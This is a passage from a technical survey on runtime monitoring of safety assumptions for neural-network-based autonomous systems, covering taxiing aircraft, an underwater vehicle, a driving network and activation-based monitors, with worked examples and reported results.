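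Safety and co-safety properties always meet this definition, because finitely many observations are enough to reveal any violation of a safety property and any satisfaction of a co-safety property. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives "f never occurs" as an example of a safety property and "eventually s is reached" as an example of a co-safety property. Only an infinite run can violate a co-safety property (*Towards Partial Monitoring*, 2021), so no monitor can ever raise an alarm about "the camera image will eventually clear". That assumption is still monitorable, because a clear image would confirm it.

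Henzinger and Saraç, citing Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) among others, add that combinations of the two classes with "and", "or" and "not" are monitorable too. But the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) show that some formulas of linear temporal logic, the usual language for such properties, are not monitorable at all. Henzinger and Saraç use the example that every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgement:

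□(req → ◇ack)

The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". On the aircraft, the request could be a report that the lens is blocked, and the acknowledgement a report that it is clear. After any finite run, the lens might still clear after every future blockage, or it might become blocked and stay blocked, so the run can neither prove nor refute the assumption that every blockage is eventually followed by a clear lens.

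An additional assumption can change this. Henzinger and Saraç suppose that if a second request comes before the first is acknowledged, no acknowledgement will ever follow. If mud on the lens behaves this way, two reports of a blocked lens in a row refute the property. However, a stronger assumption can also make a property impossible to monitor. A camera failure would refute the property "the camera never fails, and from some point on the estimate stays steady". If engineers assume that the camera never fails, no finite run can refute or confirm the remaining claim about the estimate. Henzinger and Saraç also show how to construct, for any property, an assumption under which every violation can be detected in finite time. For a property such as "the image is clear infinitely often", the construction returns the property itself, so engineers would have to assume what the monitor was supposed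 to check.

The theory so far assumes that the monitor can read every signal the property mentions, but the taxiing aircraft can't read its true position. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta) builds monitors from a property and a full or partial model of the system. A model can link hidden quantities to visible ones, as the motion model does for TaxiNet. Such a monitor can also check whether the run follows the model, so besides "satisfied", "violated" and "open" it can answer that the model is wrong. The TaxiNet monitor could never give that answer, because no sequence of outputs can contradict a model that allows any output at any time. A second source of position data would make a contradiction possible. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues,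 2024) extends the approach to properties with time limits.

### Five kinds of assumption about the aircraft

The table applies these distinctions to the taxiing aircraft. The examples are invented, apart from the 96% figure.

| Kind | Example | What one run can show | What a monitor can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on an observed signal | Image brightness stays within a set range | One reading refutes it | Nothing else needed |
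| Bound on perception error | The estimated offset is within 2 m of the true one | Refutes it only if ground truth is available | A second sensor with a known error |
| Eventual recovery | After a sudden jump, the estimate eventually becomes steady again | Can confirm one recovery, but never refutes it | A deadline |
| Probability | The network places a centred aircraft in the centre band at least 96% of the time | Never refutes it outright | A statistical test |
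| Property of all inputs | No slight change in the brightness of any image shifts the estimate by more than 0.5 m | Tests it only at the images met | A check on each image |

**Bounds on observed signals**, like the water tank's flow limit, are safety properties of values the aircraft can read. They are easy to check, but the check may be useless. For example, a monitor could test that the estimated offset stays below 8 m. TaxiNet's outputs are scaled to always lie in the safe range, so this monitor would not raise an alarm even if the aircraft rolled onto the grass.

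**Bounds on perception error** have the same logical form, and one bad estimate would refute them if the monitor had the true offset. A satellite receiver can partly substitute for the true offset. If the receiver is accurate to 1 m and the estimate to 2 m, the two can differ by at most 3 m. A difference of 4 m refutes one of the two bounds, but doesn't show which. A difference of 2.9 m raises no alarm, though the estimate could be off by 3.9 m. If the aircraft has no second sensor, a monitor may still estimate the true offset from a model.

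Eventual recovery becomes refutable once it has a deadline, since "steady again within 5 seconds" is a safety property. The deadline makes the assumption stricter, so a recovery after 6 seconds violates it. A suitable deadline follows from the geometry. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s is 2.7 m to the right of the line and points 11.7 degrees to the right. It moves sideways at about 1 m/s and has 5.3 m left, so it reaches the 8 m limit in a little over 5 seconds. The alarm has to come early enough for the aircraft to correct its course within that time.

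For properties that mix refutable and non-refutable parts, *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) proposes monitoring the nearest safety property and the nearest co-safety property instead. For example, the nearest safety property to "the heading stays below 35 degrees, and every jump in the estimate is followed by a recovery" is the first half alone. A monitor for it catches every violation that a finite run can reveal, but does not check for recovery.

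**Probabilities** other than 0 and 1 are compatible with any finite run. If the network is right about a centred aircraft 96.2% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of three errors in a row is about 1 in 18,000. Such a streak is strong evidence against the 96.2% figure but doesn't refute it, because a network that meets the figure will also produce one over enough images. A statistical monitor needs a threshold, set in advance, for how much evidence triggers an alarm, and this threshold also determines how often it raises a false one. The monitor also needs ground truth to count errors, so for perception, checking a probability has the same problem as checking the error bound.

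The probabilities used in the proof are estimates. Păsăreanu notes in her slides that frequencies counted on a set of images can differ from the true probabilities. In related work, her team therefore calculated confidence intervals for the probability that the aircraft stays within its limits. These intervals still depend on the images being representative of the taxiway.

**Properties of all inputs** cover far more images than any aircraft will see, so no number of images can confirm them, though a single image can refute one if the monitor varies it slightly and the estimate changes too much. The guarantee for one run needs robustness only at the images in that run, so Păsăreanu's slides suggest running a robustness certifier on each image as it arrives. This program proves that small changes to the image leave the output unchanged, but the output may still be incorrect, because a network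 can be consistently wrong about an image and all its neighbours.

The slides suggest out-of-distribution detectors for unfamiliar images. They also report on a third kind of guard, which uses rules about the network's internal activity, learned from training data, to flag outputs that are likely wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed these rules. The reference event is a wrong model output, but the slides don't report how many of the 1,983 rejected images the network got right.

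### What NASA monitors on a similar aircraft

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) shows which of these assumptions engineers choose in practice. The system, at NASA's Ames Research Center, also estimates offset and heading from camera images with a neural network, and it runs in a flight simulator. The paper sets out 28 requirements for a monitor that reads the system's signals once a second. It states that these signals cannot contain ground truth. They include measurements from a navigation source such as GPS, but the paper does not treat those measurements as verified.

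Nearly all of the requirements either bound an observed signal or set a condition with a time limit. For instance, image blur must stay below a threshold, and the estimates must not jump around. No requirement bounds the perception error during taxiing. However, one compares the network's first estimates with the starting position from the navigation system. This checks the kind of starting state that is assumed in the TaxiNet monitor. Another requires that the estimates not stay constant for long, which would catch the frozen output that the TaxiNet monitor permits.

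The rule closest to "the aircraft eventually recovers" has a deadline. An aircraft near the right edge must not point further right for more than 10 seconds in a row. The monitor checks this rule using the network's own estimates, so it can miss the case that matters most. If an aircraft is at the right edge but the network estimates that it is in the centre, as TaxiNet often did for aircraft in its right band, the monitor never starts counting the 10 seconds.

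He and Schumann obtained most thresholds and time limits by statistical analysis. Their software simulates a taxi run of about three minutes, updates a statistical model of where the system performs safely, and selects the next run expected to be most informative, often near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. During operation, the monitor can compare a reading with a threshold exactly, but the claim that the aircraft is safe below the threshold rests on a limited number of simulations run beforehand.

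The clearest example is a time-of-day rule. The designers had trained the network on images taken at 9 a.m. In the simulations it did well in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that caused errors. Because the monitor can check the time more easily than it can detect whether a shadow is causing errors, the requirement is that the system operates only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. If alarms are judged against actual failures to track the centreline, an alarm on an overcast afternoon may well be false, and the monitor could miss a failure on a dark winter morning.

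The monitor also tolerates short, infrequent violations of its requirements. He and Schumann write that it would otherwise raise too many false alarms, but they don't report how many false alarms remain or how many real violations the monitor misses. At one reading per second, ignoring even two bad readings delays the alarm by 2 seconds, and the aircraft in the deadline example had 5 seconds before it reached the limit.

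## Estimating hidden assumptions on an underwater vehicle

Some assumptions concern quantities that no onboard sensor can measure, so a single run may never refute them. A monitor can still estimate the probability that they hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) builds such an estimate, called a confidence, for each of two assumptions and combines the two estimates into one figure for the whole proof.

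One of the two test systems is an unmanned underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and inspects it for cracks. It comes from a challenge problem set by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The vehicle counts as safe if, for the next 30 seconds, it stays between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline, which is the range of its side-looking sonar. A neural network steers it, issuing a command every 2 seconds. In the test scenario, the vehicle starts 12 to 22 m from the pipeline, heads towards it at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees, and has to make a sharp left turn before the distance falls below 10 m.

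### Two assumptions and two monitors

The proof covers the neural controller together with equations for the vehicle's motion, and it has two assumptions.

The region assumption is that the vehicle's distance and heading lie in a region where verification succeeded. To find this region, the team divides the possible states into small boxes and runs the verification program on each. A box can fail verification without being dangerous, because the program may have run out of time or its estimates may have become too coarse.

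The motion assumption is that the vehicle's movement and sensor readings match the identified model's predictions to within an error bound. The model allows for a heading sensor that lags during turns. In the model, the measured heading is the true heading plus a multiple of the commanded turn, and that multiple can be from −0.1 to 1.5. If it is 0.5, a commanded turn of 10 degrees makes the reading wrong by 5 degrees. The vehicle therefore can't determine directly from its sensor readings whether it is in the verified region.

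A particle filter estimates this instead. It works in four steps:

1. It starts with a large number of guesses, called particles, each consisting of a distance and a heading.
2. After each command, it moves every particle as the motion model predicts.
3. It computes the sensor reading that each particle would produce, and gives more weight to the particles whose readings are close to the actual one.
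4. It outputs the share of the total weight that lies in the verified region.

If particles with 90% of the weight are in the region, the output is 0.9. But step 2 relies on the motion assumption. If a fin jams, the particles turn but the vehicle doesn't, so the filter may place the vehicle in the wrong spot until the readings correct it. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that a monitor is valid only if its mapping from physical states to observable events is correct. Ruchkin and colleagues leave monitoring the monitors' own assumptions to future work.

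*ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) describes the test behind the second monitor. A motion model has parameters whose exact values are unknown. The tool tries random values and checks whether the model, given the same commands, can reproduce the latest observations to within a set error. A single match proves that the observations are consistent with the model. A mismatch rules out the tested value and those close to it, because a small change in the parameters can change the model's output only by a limited amount.

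In the team's test on the underwater vehicle, the permitted error was 0.19, and the output could change by at most 64 times the change in the parameters. A parameter value whose output missed by 0.83 would therefore rule out every value within (0.83 − 0.19)/64 = 0.01 of it. The tool computes a lower bound on the share of the parameter space ruled out so far and uses it as the confidence that the observations are inconsistent with the model.

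Carpenter and colleagues ran this test on 36 simulated recordings, half of them from a vehicle with a damaged fin. The tool found 21 recordings consistent with the model, so at least three of these came from a damaged vehicle. These count as misses if the tool is meant to detect fin damage, but not if it is meant to detect departures from the model, since some version of the model can produce those recordings. Finding a match took less than half a second. Ruling out most of the parameter space took too long for use in operation, so the team suggests treating observations as suspect if the tool finds no match quickly.

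Ruchkin and colleagues apply this tool to the last four observations. Their second monitor outputs 1 if it finds a match. Otherwise, it outputs a number based on the share of the parameter space ruled out.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Neither output is a reliable probability yet. A monitor is calibrated if its assumption holds on 90% of the occasions when it outputs 0.9, on 60% of the occasions when it outputs 0.6, and so on. To bring the monitors closer to this, the team uses Platt scaling, a standard technique that passes each score m through a curve with two adjustable numbers, c and d:

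m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m / (1 − m)) + d))

With c = −1 and d = 0, the scores don't change. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91, which would suit an overconfident monitor. The team fits c and d to simulated runs, where the ground truth is available. Each monitor can have its own set of runs, so different teams could develop the monitors separately.

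Two measures describe the error that remains. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the assumption actually holds. The conservative calibration error, which Ruchkin and colleagues introduced, is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds that frequency. A monitor is conservative if this error is zero or less. For example, a monitor might output 0.9 half of the time, when its assumption holds 80% of the time, and 0.6 the other half, when it holds 90% of the time. The expected error is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, but the conservative error is only 0.1 because it counts only overconfidence. Ruchkin and colleagues chose this measure because they consider missed violations unsafe and false alarms safe.

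The fitting procedure can also favour caution. A weight λ sets how heavily overconfidence counts, and at λ = 0.5 it counts the same as underconfidence. At λ = 0.8 it counts four times as much, so if an assumption holds 90% of the time at a given score, the best output for that score is about 0.69 instead of 0.9.

### Combining the two confidences

The proof depends on both assumptions. If the confidence is 0.9 in the region assumption and 0.8 in the motion assumption, and the two are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

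Without independence, the probability that both assumptions hold may be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. The region assumption fails on 10% of occasions and the motion assumption on 20%. If they never fail together, at least one fails on 30% of occasions, which leaves 0.7. If the region assumption fails only when the motion assumption does, at least one fails on 20%, which leaves 0.8. The product, 0.72, is therefore at most 0.02 too high. The error can be larger at lower confidences. For two confidences of 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the true probability may be anything from 0 to 0.5.

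A shared cause of failure, such as a jammed fin that also carries the vehicle out of the verified region, pushes the true figure towards the upper end. The product is then too low, which is the safe direction. (Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, which appears to be the wrong way round.)

*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, an earlier position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues about the same kind of vehicle, gives murky water as an example of a shared cause. A blurred sonar image can make the obstacle detector miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there, or get the distance wrong. The paper therefore proposes one probability model for all the assumptions about a component, instead of separate monitors.

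The position paper also argues against requiring every assumption to hold at all times. It lists six assumptions, including that the detector never misses an obstacle and that it measures the distance to an obstacle accurately. While the detector reports no obstacle, the controller doesn't use the distance, so an error in it can't invalidate the proof. Once the detector reports an obstacle, a missed detection is no longer the concern. Leaving out assumptions that are irrelevant at the moment keeps the combined confidence from being needlessly low.

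The 2022 experiments compare the product with four alternatives. A weighted average of 0.9 and 0.8 lies between them, for example at 0.85, although the probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed 0.8. Squaring the product gives a more cautious estimate of 0.72² ≈ 0.52. The other two, logistic regression and a Bayesian estimator that updates its confidence step by step, learn from data how to combine the monitors' outputs. They need recordings of both monitors and both assumptions together, so teams can't develop the monitors entirely separately.

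The bound involves squaring because the combined output doesn't determine the two monitors' individual outputs. A combined output of 0.72 can come from 0.9 and 0.8, from 0.72 and 1, or from 0.85 and 0.85, but neither number can be below 0.72. If the monitors are perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed probability that both assumptions hold is therefore only 0.72 × 0.72, or 0.52. With calibration errors of up to 0.05 in each monitor, it drops to 0.67 × 0.67, or 0.45. Both bounds hold only if the assumptions are independent among the occasions with the same combined output, and each monitor contains all the relevant information about its own assumption.

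### From assumptions to safety

The vehicle's operator wants to know whether it will stay in range, and the assumptions matter only because they help answer that question. Ruchkin and colleagues prove two results that connect the assumptions to whether the vehicle stays in range.

The first concerns overconfidence. If verification succeeded under the combined assumptions, and the combined confidence is never more than e above the probability that those assumptions hold, then it is never more than e above the probability of safety. Because the proof is sound, every run that satisfies the assumptions is safe. Some runs that violate them may be safe too, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. With e = 0.05, a confidence of 0.72 means that the vehicle is safe with a probability of at least 0.67.

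The second result concerns alarms. Low confidence in the assumptions predicts danger only if violating them usually leads to failure. If most violations were as harmless as the slick road was for the braking car at 15 m/s, most alarms would be false, because no failure would follow. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore call assumptions safety-relevant up to a bound e if at most a share e of the modelled runs that violate them are safe. Similarly, they call the model itself safety-relevant if at most a small share of the real runs it can't reproduce are safe.

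If the bounds are e₁ for the model and e₂ for the assumptions, a run that violates the assumptions is safe with probability at most e₁ + e₂. If the combined confidence has an expected calibration error of e₃ with respect to the assumptions, its error with respect to safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. The first result holds without either bound.

It is hard to verify a system under assumptions that are also safety-relevant. A system verified only for perfect sensors would violate its assumptions almost constantly, and so its monitor would raise alarms almost constantly. Allowing for more noise and more kinds of motion makes the assumptions hold in more of the safe runs, but it also makes the model harder to verify. The team started with simple models that it could verify and extended them step by step, for example by adding the lag in the heading sensor.

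### The experiments of 2022

The second test system is the mountain car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. An underpowered car in a valley has to back up the opposite slope to gain enough speed to climb the hill ahead. The car counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption relates the starting position to the sensor noise, and the other is that the car moves as the model predicts on the less steep of two possible hills. The team ran 2,002 simulations, choosing either hill with equal probability and adding random disturbances that the model does not include, and obtained 196,449 predictions.

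The team ran 194 simulations of the underwater vehicle in a detailed simulator whose exact equations they didn't know. Some runs started outside the verified region, and each run had a 33% chance of a stuck fin, which would limit the turn rate. The monitors made 20 predictions per run, 3,880 in all. Predictions from the same run resemble each other, so they provide less information than 3,880 independent predictions would.

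The table gives the results with neutral calibration, averaged over 20 random splits of the data into equal halves for tuning and testing. The reference event is a system failure, meaning that the car is late or the vehicle leaves its range. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Calibration alone is not enough to judge a monitor, since one that always outputs the average safety rate is calibrated but cannot tell safe cases from unsafe ones.

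| Monitor | Car: AUC | Car: expected error | Car: conservative error | Vehicle: AUC | Vehicle: expected error | Vehicle: conservative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption (start or region) | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second assumption (motion) | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.807 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
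| Squared product | 0.784 | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.821 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.829 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Bayesian estimator | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.917 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

The product is clearly better than either monitor alone on the mountain car, but on the underwater vehicle it improves only slightly on the region monitor, and the difference in expected error is well within the variation between repetitions. The Bayesian estimator is by far the best at separating safe from unsafe vehicle runs, but its probabilities are the least accurate of all on the mountain car.

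The scores depend heavily on whether the monitor is evaluated against its own assumption or against safety. Against its own assumption, the first mountain-car monitor has an AUC of 0.987 and an expected error of 0.021. Against safety, the same outputs have an AUC of 0.699 and an expected error of 0.285, because the car can also fail on the steeper hill, which this monitor doesn't check. With cautious calibration, the monitor is conservative about its own assumption (−0.002) but overstates safety by up to 0.465. The theorem about overconfidence doesn't apply to this monitor, since it requires confidence in all the assumptions the proof needs. For the combined monitors, the conservative error is never larger for safety than for the assumptions, as the theorem predicts.

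Among the runs that violated the assumptions, 18% of the mountain-car runs and 6% of the vehicle runs were still safe. If alarms are judged against system failures, the same shares of a perfect assumption monitor's alarms would therefore be false. These low shares help explain why the combined monitors predict safety as well as they do. They hold for the disturbances that the team chose to simulate, which include an unusually dangerous violation, a stuck fin just before a sharp turn.

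The paper sets no threshold for an alarm, so it gives no false-alarm rate, miss rate or detection delay. An operator who wanted to switch to a fallback when confidence fell below 0.7, for example, would have to measure all three separately.

### When cautious tuning failed

The team repeated the experiments with λ = 0.8 to make the monitors more cautious. On the underwater vehicle, the conservative error of the product fell from 0.184 to −0.08, so the monitor no longer overstated safety at any level of confidence. But its expected error rose from 0.107 to 0.31, which means it now understated safety by a wide margin. The AUC hardly changed, because this kind of tuning mostly shifts the stated probabilities and has little effect on how the cases are ranked.

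On the mountain car, the conservative error of the product fell only slightly, from 0.180 to 0.176, while its expected error rose from 0.129 to 0.223. The team traced the failure to the motion monitor, whose outputs became more cautious on average, though those of 0.9 and above became less cautious. Squaring the product didn't help either, because the overconfidence was again between 0.9 and 1, and squaring changes numbers near 1 very little (0.98² is 0.96). Logistic regression did become more cautious on both systems, but it needs the joint recordings.

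This failure matters because an operator would let the vehicle continue at a confidence above 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning, not as the final measure of safety. They also call for calibration methods that are guaranteed to be conservative, unlike Platt scaling.

### Later work

The 2022 paper treats it as very difficult to obtain a new guarantee during operation once the old one has lapsed. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) does part of the verification during operation. A neural certificate is a learned function that proves a controller safe if the function meets certain conditions. At each step, a monitor over-approximates the set of states the system could reach within a short horizon and checks whether the certificate meets those conditions there. The monitor can then activate a fallback before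 the system leaves the certified region.

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a state is in the verified region with a table of probabilities. Before operation, a model checker computes, for each small box of states and each command, the lowest probability that the system stays safe for a set number of steps. During operation, the monitor looks up the boxes where the system might be and weights their entries by the state estimator's probabilities. For example, if the system has a 0.9 probability of being in a box with an entry of 0.99 and is otherwise in a box with an entry of 0.5, the result is 0.94, whereas using only the most likely box would give 0.99. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the result never overstates safety if the model is conservative and the state estimator is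 calibrated. That calibration remains an assumption, as it was for the particle filter. They tested the method on simulated water tanks.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, ask whether a proof still applies when a camera-guided system moves to a new environment. They proceed in three steps:

1. They count how often the vision network makes each size of error in the original environment, and put a confidence interval around each frequency.
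2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of safety that any frequencies within these intervals allow, written 1 − β.
3. They collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error frequencies lie within the same intervals.

The result is a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals are more likely to cover the new environment, but they lower the probability of safety that the model checker can prove. This work complements the monitors of 2022 but doesn't replace them, because its third step happens before deployment and needs the true state for every image.

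In a simulated task where an agent had to reach a waypoint, 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the original environment, and 0 for ten environments with shifted errors. This separated the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because the agent's success rate was 100% in the original environment and at most about 50% in the shifted ones. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they couldn't establish whether those lay outside the model.

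They also verified a mountain car that estimates its position from noisy images. They report a safety probability of at least 0.9991 for two starting states, both only a few steps from the goal and at or near top speed. They summarize the new environment by the median of 1 − γ over all boxes of states, because boxes with little data would otherwise dominate. Their theorem, however, covers the most cautious version, which uses the lowest value. With the median, up to half of the boxes may fit the new environment worse than the reported figure indicates, including those that matter most for safety.

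## Checking a driving network's activations against recorded bounds

The underwater vehicle's monitors had to estimate whether their assumptions held, because no sensor could read the vehicle's true state. An assumption about a neural network's activations is easier to check, because the computer running the network can read them exactly. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) bases a safety proof on such an assumption.

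The team studied a network that the carmaker Audi developed. It takes a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and the direction the car should face there. It serves as a backup for a conventional system, which first identifies objects and lane markings. The team wanted to prove, for example, that the network's output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends right.

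### A proof that starts near the end of the network

Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, and a network of this kind can have millions of neurons, too many for verification tools. The team avoided both problems by leaving most of the network out of the proof. A network is a sequence of layers, and each neuron in a layer computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before. The method has five steps:

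1. Choose a layer close to the output and compute its activations for every training image. Here the images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes.
2. Record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, for example −0.1 and 0.6. Together, these bounds describe the recorded region.
3. Train a small second network, the characterizer, which reads the same activations and reports whether the road bends to the right. People label the images for this training.
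4. Let a solver search the whole region for activations at which the characterizer reports a right bend and the remaining layers steer far left. If there are none, the property is proved for the region.
5. During operation, compare each activation with its bounds and raise an alarm if any is outside.

Step 4 covers every combination of activations within the bounds, including many that no image produces. As an invented example that leaves out the characterizer, suppose the layer has two neurons, a and b, the steering output is 2a − b, and anything above 0.8 counts as far left. If a ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 and b from 0.2 to 0.5, the maximum output is 1.0, at a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, so the proof fails. But if the two neurons tend to rise together, a may never have exceeded b by more than 0.1 in the data. Adding this bound lowers the maximum to 0.7, and the proof succeeds. Cheng and colleagues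 found that plain ranges were often too coarse, and they sometimes added bounds on the difference between neighbouring neurons.

The researchers proved that the Audi network cannot suggest steering far left on a right bend, provided the assumptions hold. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on there, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. For some road situations, they could not state the property to be proved. For example, a characterizer for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the network's last layers discard information that the waypoint doesn't depend on.

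### How the car can turn the wrong way without an alarm

The proof assumes that the activations lie in the recorded region, and the monitor reads those same activations. The monitor therefore has no misses or false alarms if the reference event is an activation outside the region. For any image, even random noise, the proof guarantees that the network does not steer far left if the activations are in the region and the characterizer reports a right bend.

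However, this doesn't show that the network has recognized the road. Suppose snow covers a right bend, and the image produces the same activations as an ordinary left bend. These are within the bounds, so the monitor raises no alarm. The characterizer uses the same activations and doesn't detect a right bend, so the proved property doesn't apply. The network steers left, and the car leaves the road without contradicting the proof. If the reference event is a wrong waypoint, this case counts as a miss for the monitor.

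The proof also assumes that the characterizer is right about every image, and the monitor does not check this. Cheng and colleagues also give a weaker, statistical version of the guarantee. If γ is the probability that the road bends right but the characterizer reports otherwise, they claim that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network is safe on the training images that the characterizer gets wrong. For example, if 10% of images show right bends and the characterizer overlooks 2% of those, γ is 0.2%. Engineers can measure γ only before operation, on labelled images.

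The paper gives no alarm rate for actual driving. It recommends the monitor even without a proof, because unusual activations may indicate gaps in the training data or an exit from the ODD. Most activation monitors serve this broader purpose, and researchers test them on how well they detect the network's misclassifications or unfamiliar images.

### Patterns of active neurons

A network's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether an image resembles its training data. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned about 4,000 of them to a digit with a probability of at least 0.95.

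Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, look at which neurons are active instead. They use a common type of neuron that outputs zero unless its input is positive. The monitor works as follows:

1. After training, run all training images through the network again.
2. For each correctly classified image, write 1 for every active neuron in a late layer and 0 for every inactive one.
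3. Store the patterns separately for each class in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that branches on one neuron at a time. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron.
4. Add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ places. This number of differing places is called the Hamming distance. With γ = 1, the pattern 001 also admits 101, 011 and 000. (This γ is unrelated to the probability above.)
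5. During operation, look up the new image's pattern in the diagram for the class that the network has predicted, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

Such diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the team monitors only the neurons that most affect the output. They tested the method on handwritten digits and on a German traffic-sign dataset. For the traffic signs, they monitored only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The reference event is a wrong label. The last column is the product of the two before it.

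| Test | Permitted differences (γ) | Images with an alarm | Share of alarms with a wrong label | Images with an alarm and a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 0.82% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 0.44% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 0.19% |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 3.3% |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 2.9% |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 2.9% |
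| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 2.5% |

The digit network mislabels 1.19% of the images. The monitor detects about 69% of these errors at γ = 0, but only about 16% at γ = 2. The alarms become more reliable mainly because there are so few of them. For the stop sign, enlarging the set loses a much smaller share of the detected errors, a quarter, while alarms fall by 86%. But these percentages match a sample of only 240 images, in which detected errors fell from 8 to 6.

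### Boxes around clusters

On/off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron is active. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record ranges, as in the Audi case, but use several sets of them per class:

1. For each class, collect the activation vectors of the correctly classified training images. A vector lists the activations of all neurons in the layer.
2. Group similar vectors into clusters, and keep adding clusters until a further one brings little improvement.
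3. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box that contains it, which takes two numbers per neuron.
4. During operation, raise an alarm if the new vector lies outside every box of the predicted class.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons. Four correctly classified images of class 1 produce the vectors (0.08, 0.06), (0.22, 0.16), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), rounded to two decimals. These form two clusters, so each gets its own box. One box covers 0.08 to 0.22 for the first neuron and 0.06 to 0.16 for the second, and the other covers 0.69 to 0.79 and 0.61 to 0.71.

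Two images of another class, which the network wrongly assigns to class 1, produce (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38). Suppose two new images that really belong to class 1 produce (0.58, 0.56) and (0.50, 0.48). All four vectors are outside the boxes, so the monitor raises two correct alarms and two false ones. An engineer can reduce the false alarms by moving every side of both boxes outwards:

| Distance each side moves | False alarms | Misses |
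|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 2 |

No distance lets the monitor accept every correct image and reject every network error. The second correct image is accepted only at a distance of 0.19 or more, but the first error is already accepted at 0.12. A single box around all four original vectors would also contain both errors. Wu and colleagues therefore draw boxes around known errors too, and the monitor reports "uncertain" when a vector lies in both kinds of box. With the single large box, it would report "uncertain" for both errors.

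If a proof also covers the box, enlarging the box has another drawback, because the proof must then cover the larger region. In the steering example, moving every bound outwards by a distance d raises the maximum output from 0.7 to 0.7 + 2d. If d exceeds 0.05, the proof fails because activations within the bounds could make the network steer far left.

The original experiments used standard image collections. On digits, with five classes known to the network and five unknown, Henzinger and colleagues could remove all false alarms by enlarging the boxes by 9%. They determined this figure from the test images, so new images could still cause false alarms. Their monitor checked 10,000 digits across four layers in about 2 seconds. The pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

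Wu and colleagues tested 480 box monitors on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. In most settings, the monitors had very few false alarms but a great many misses, because the boxes were too large. Smaller clusters reduced the misses, though a cluster with a single vector is useless as a reference.

### Robust and Gaussian variants

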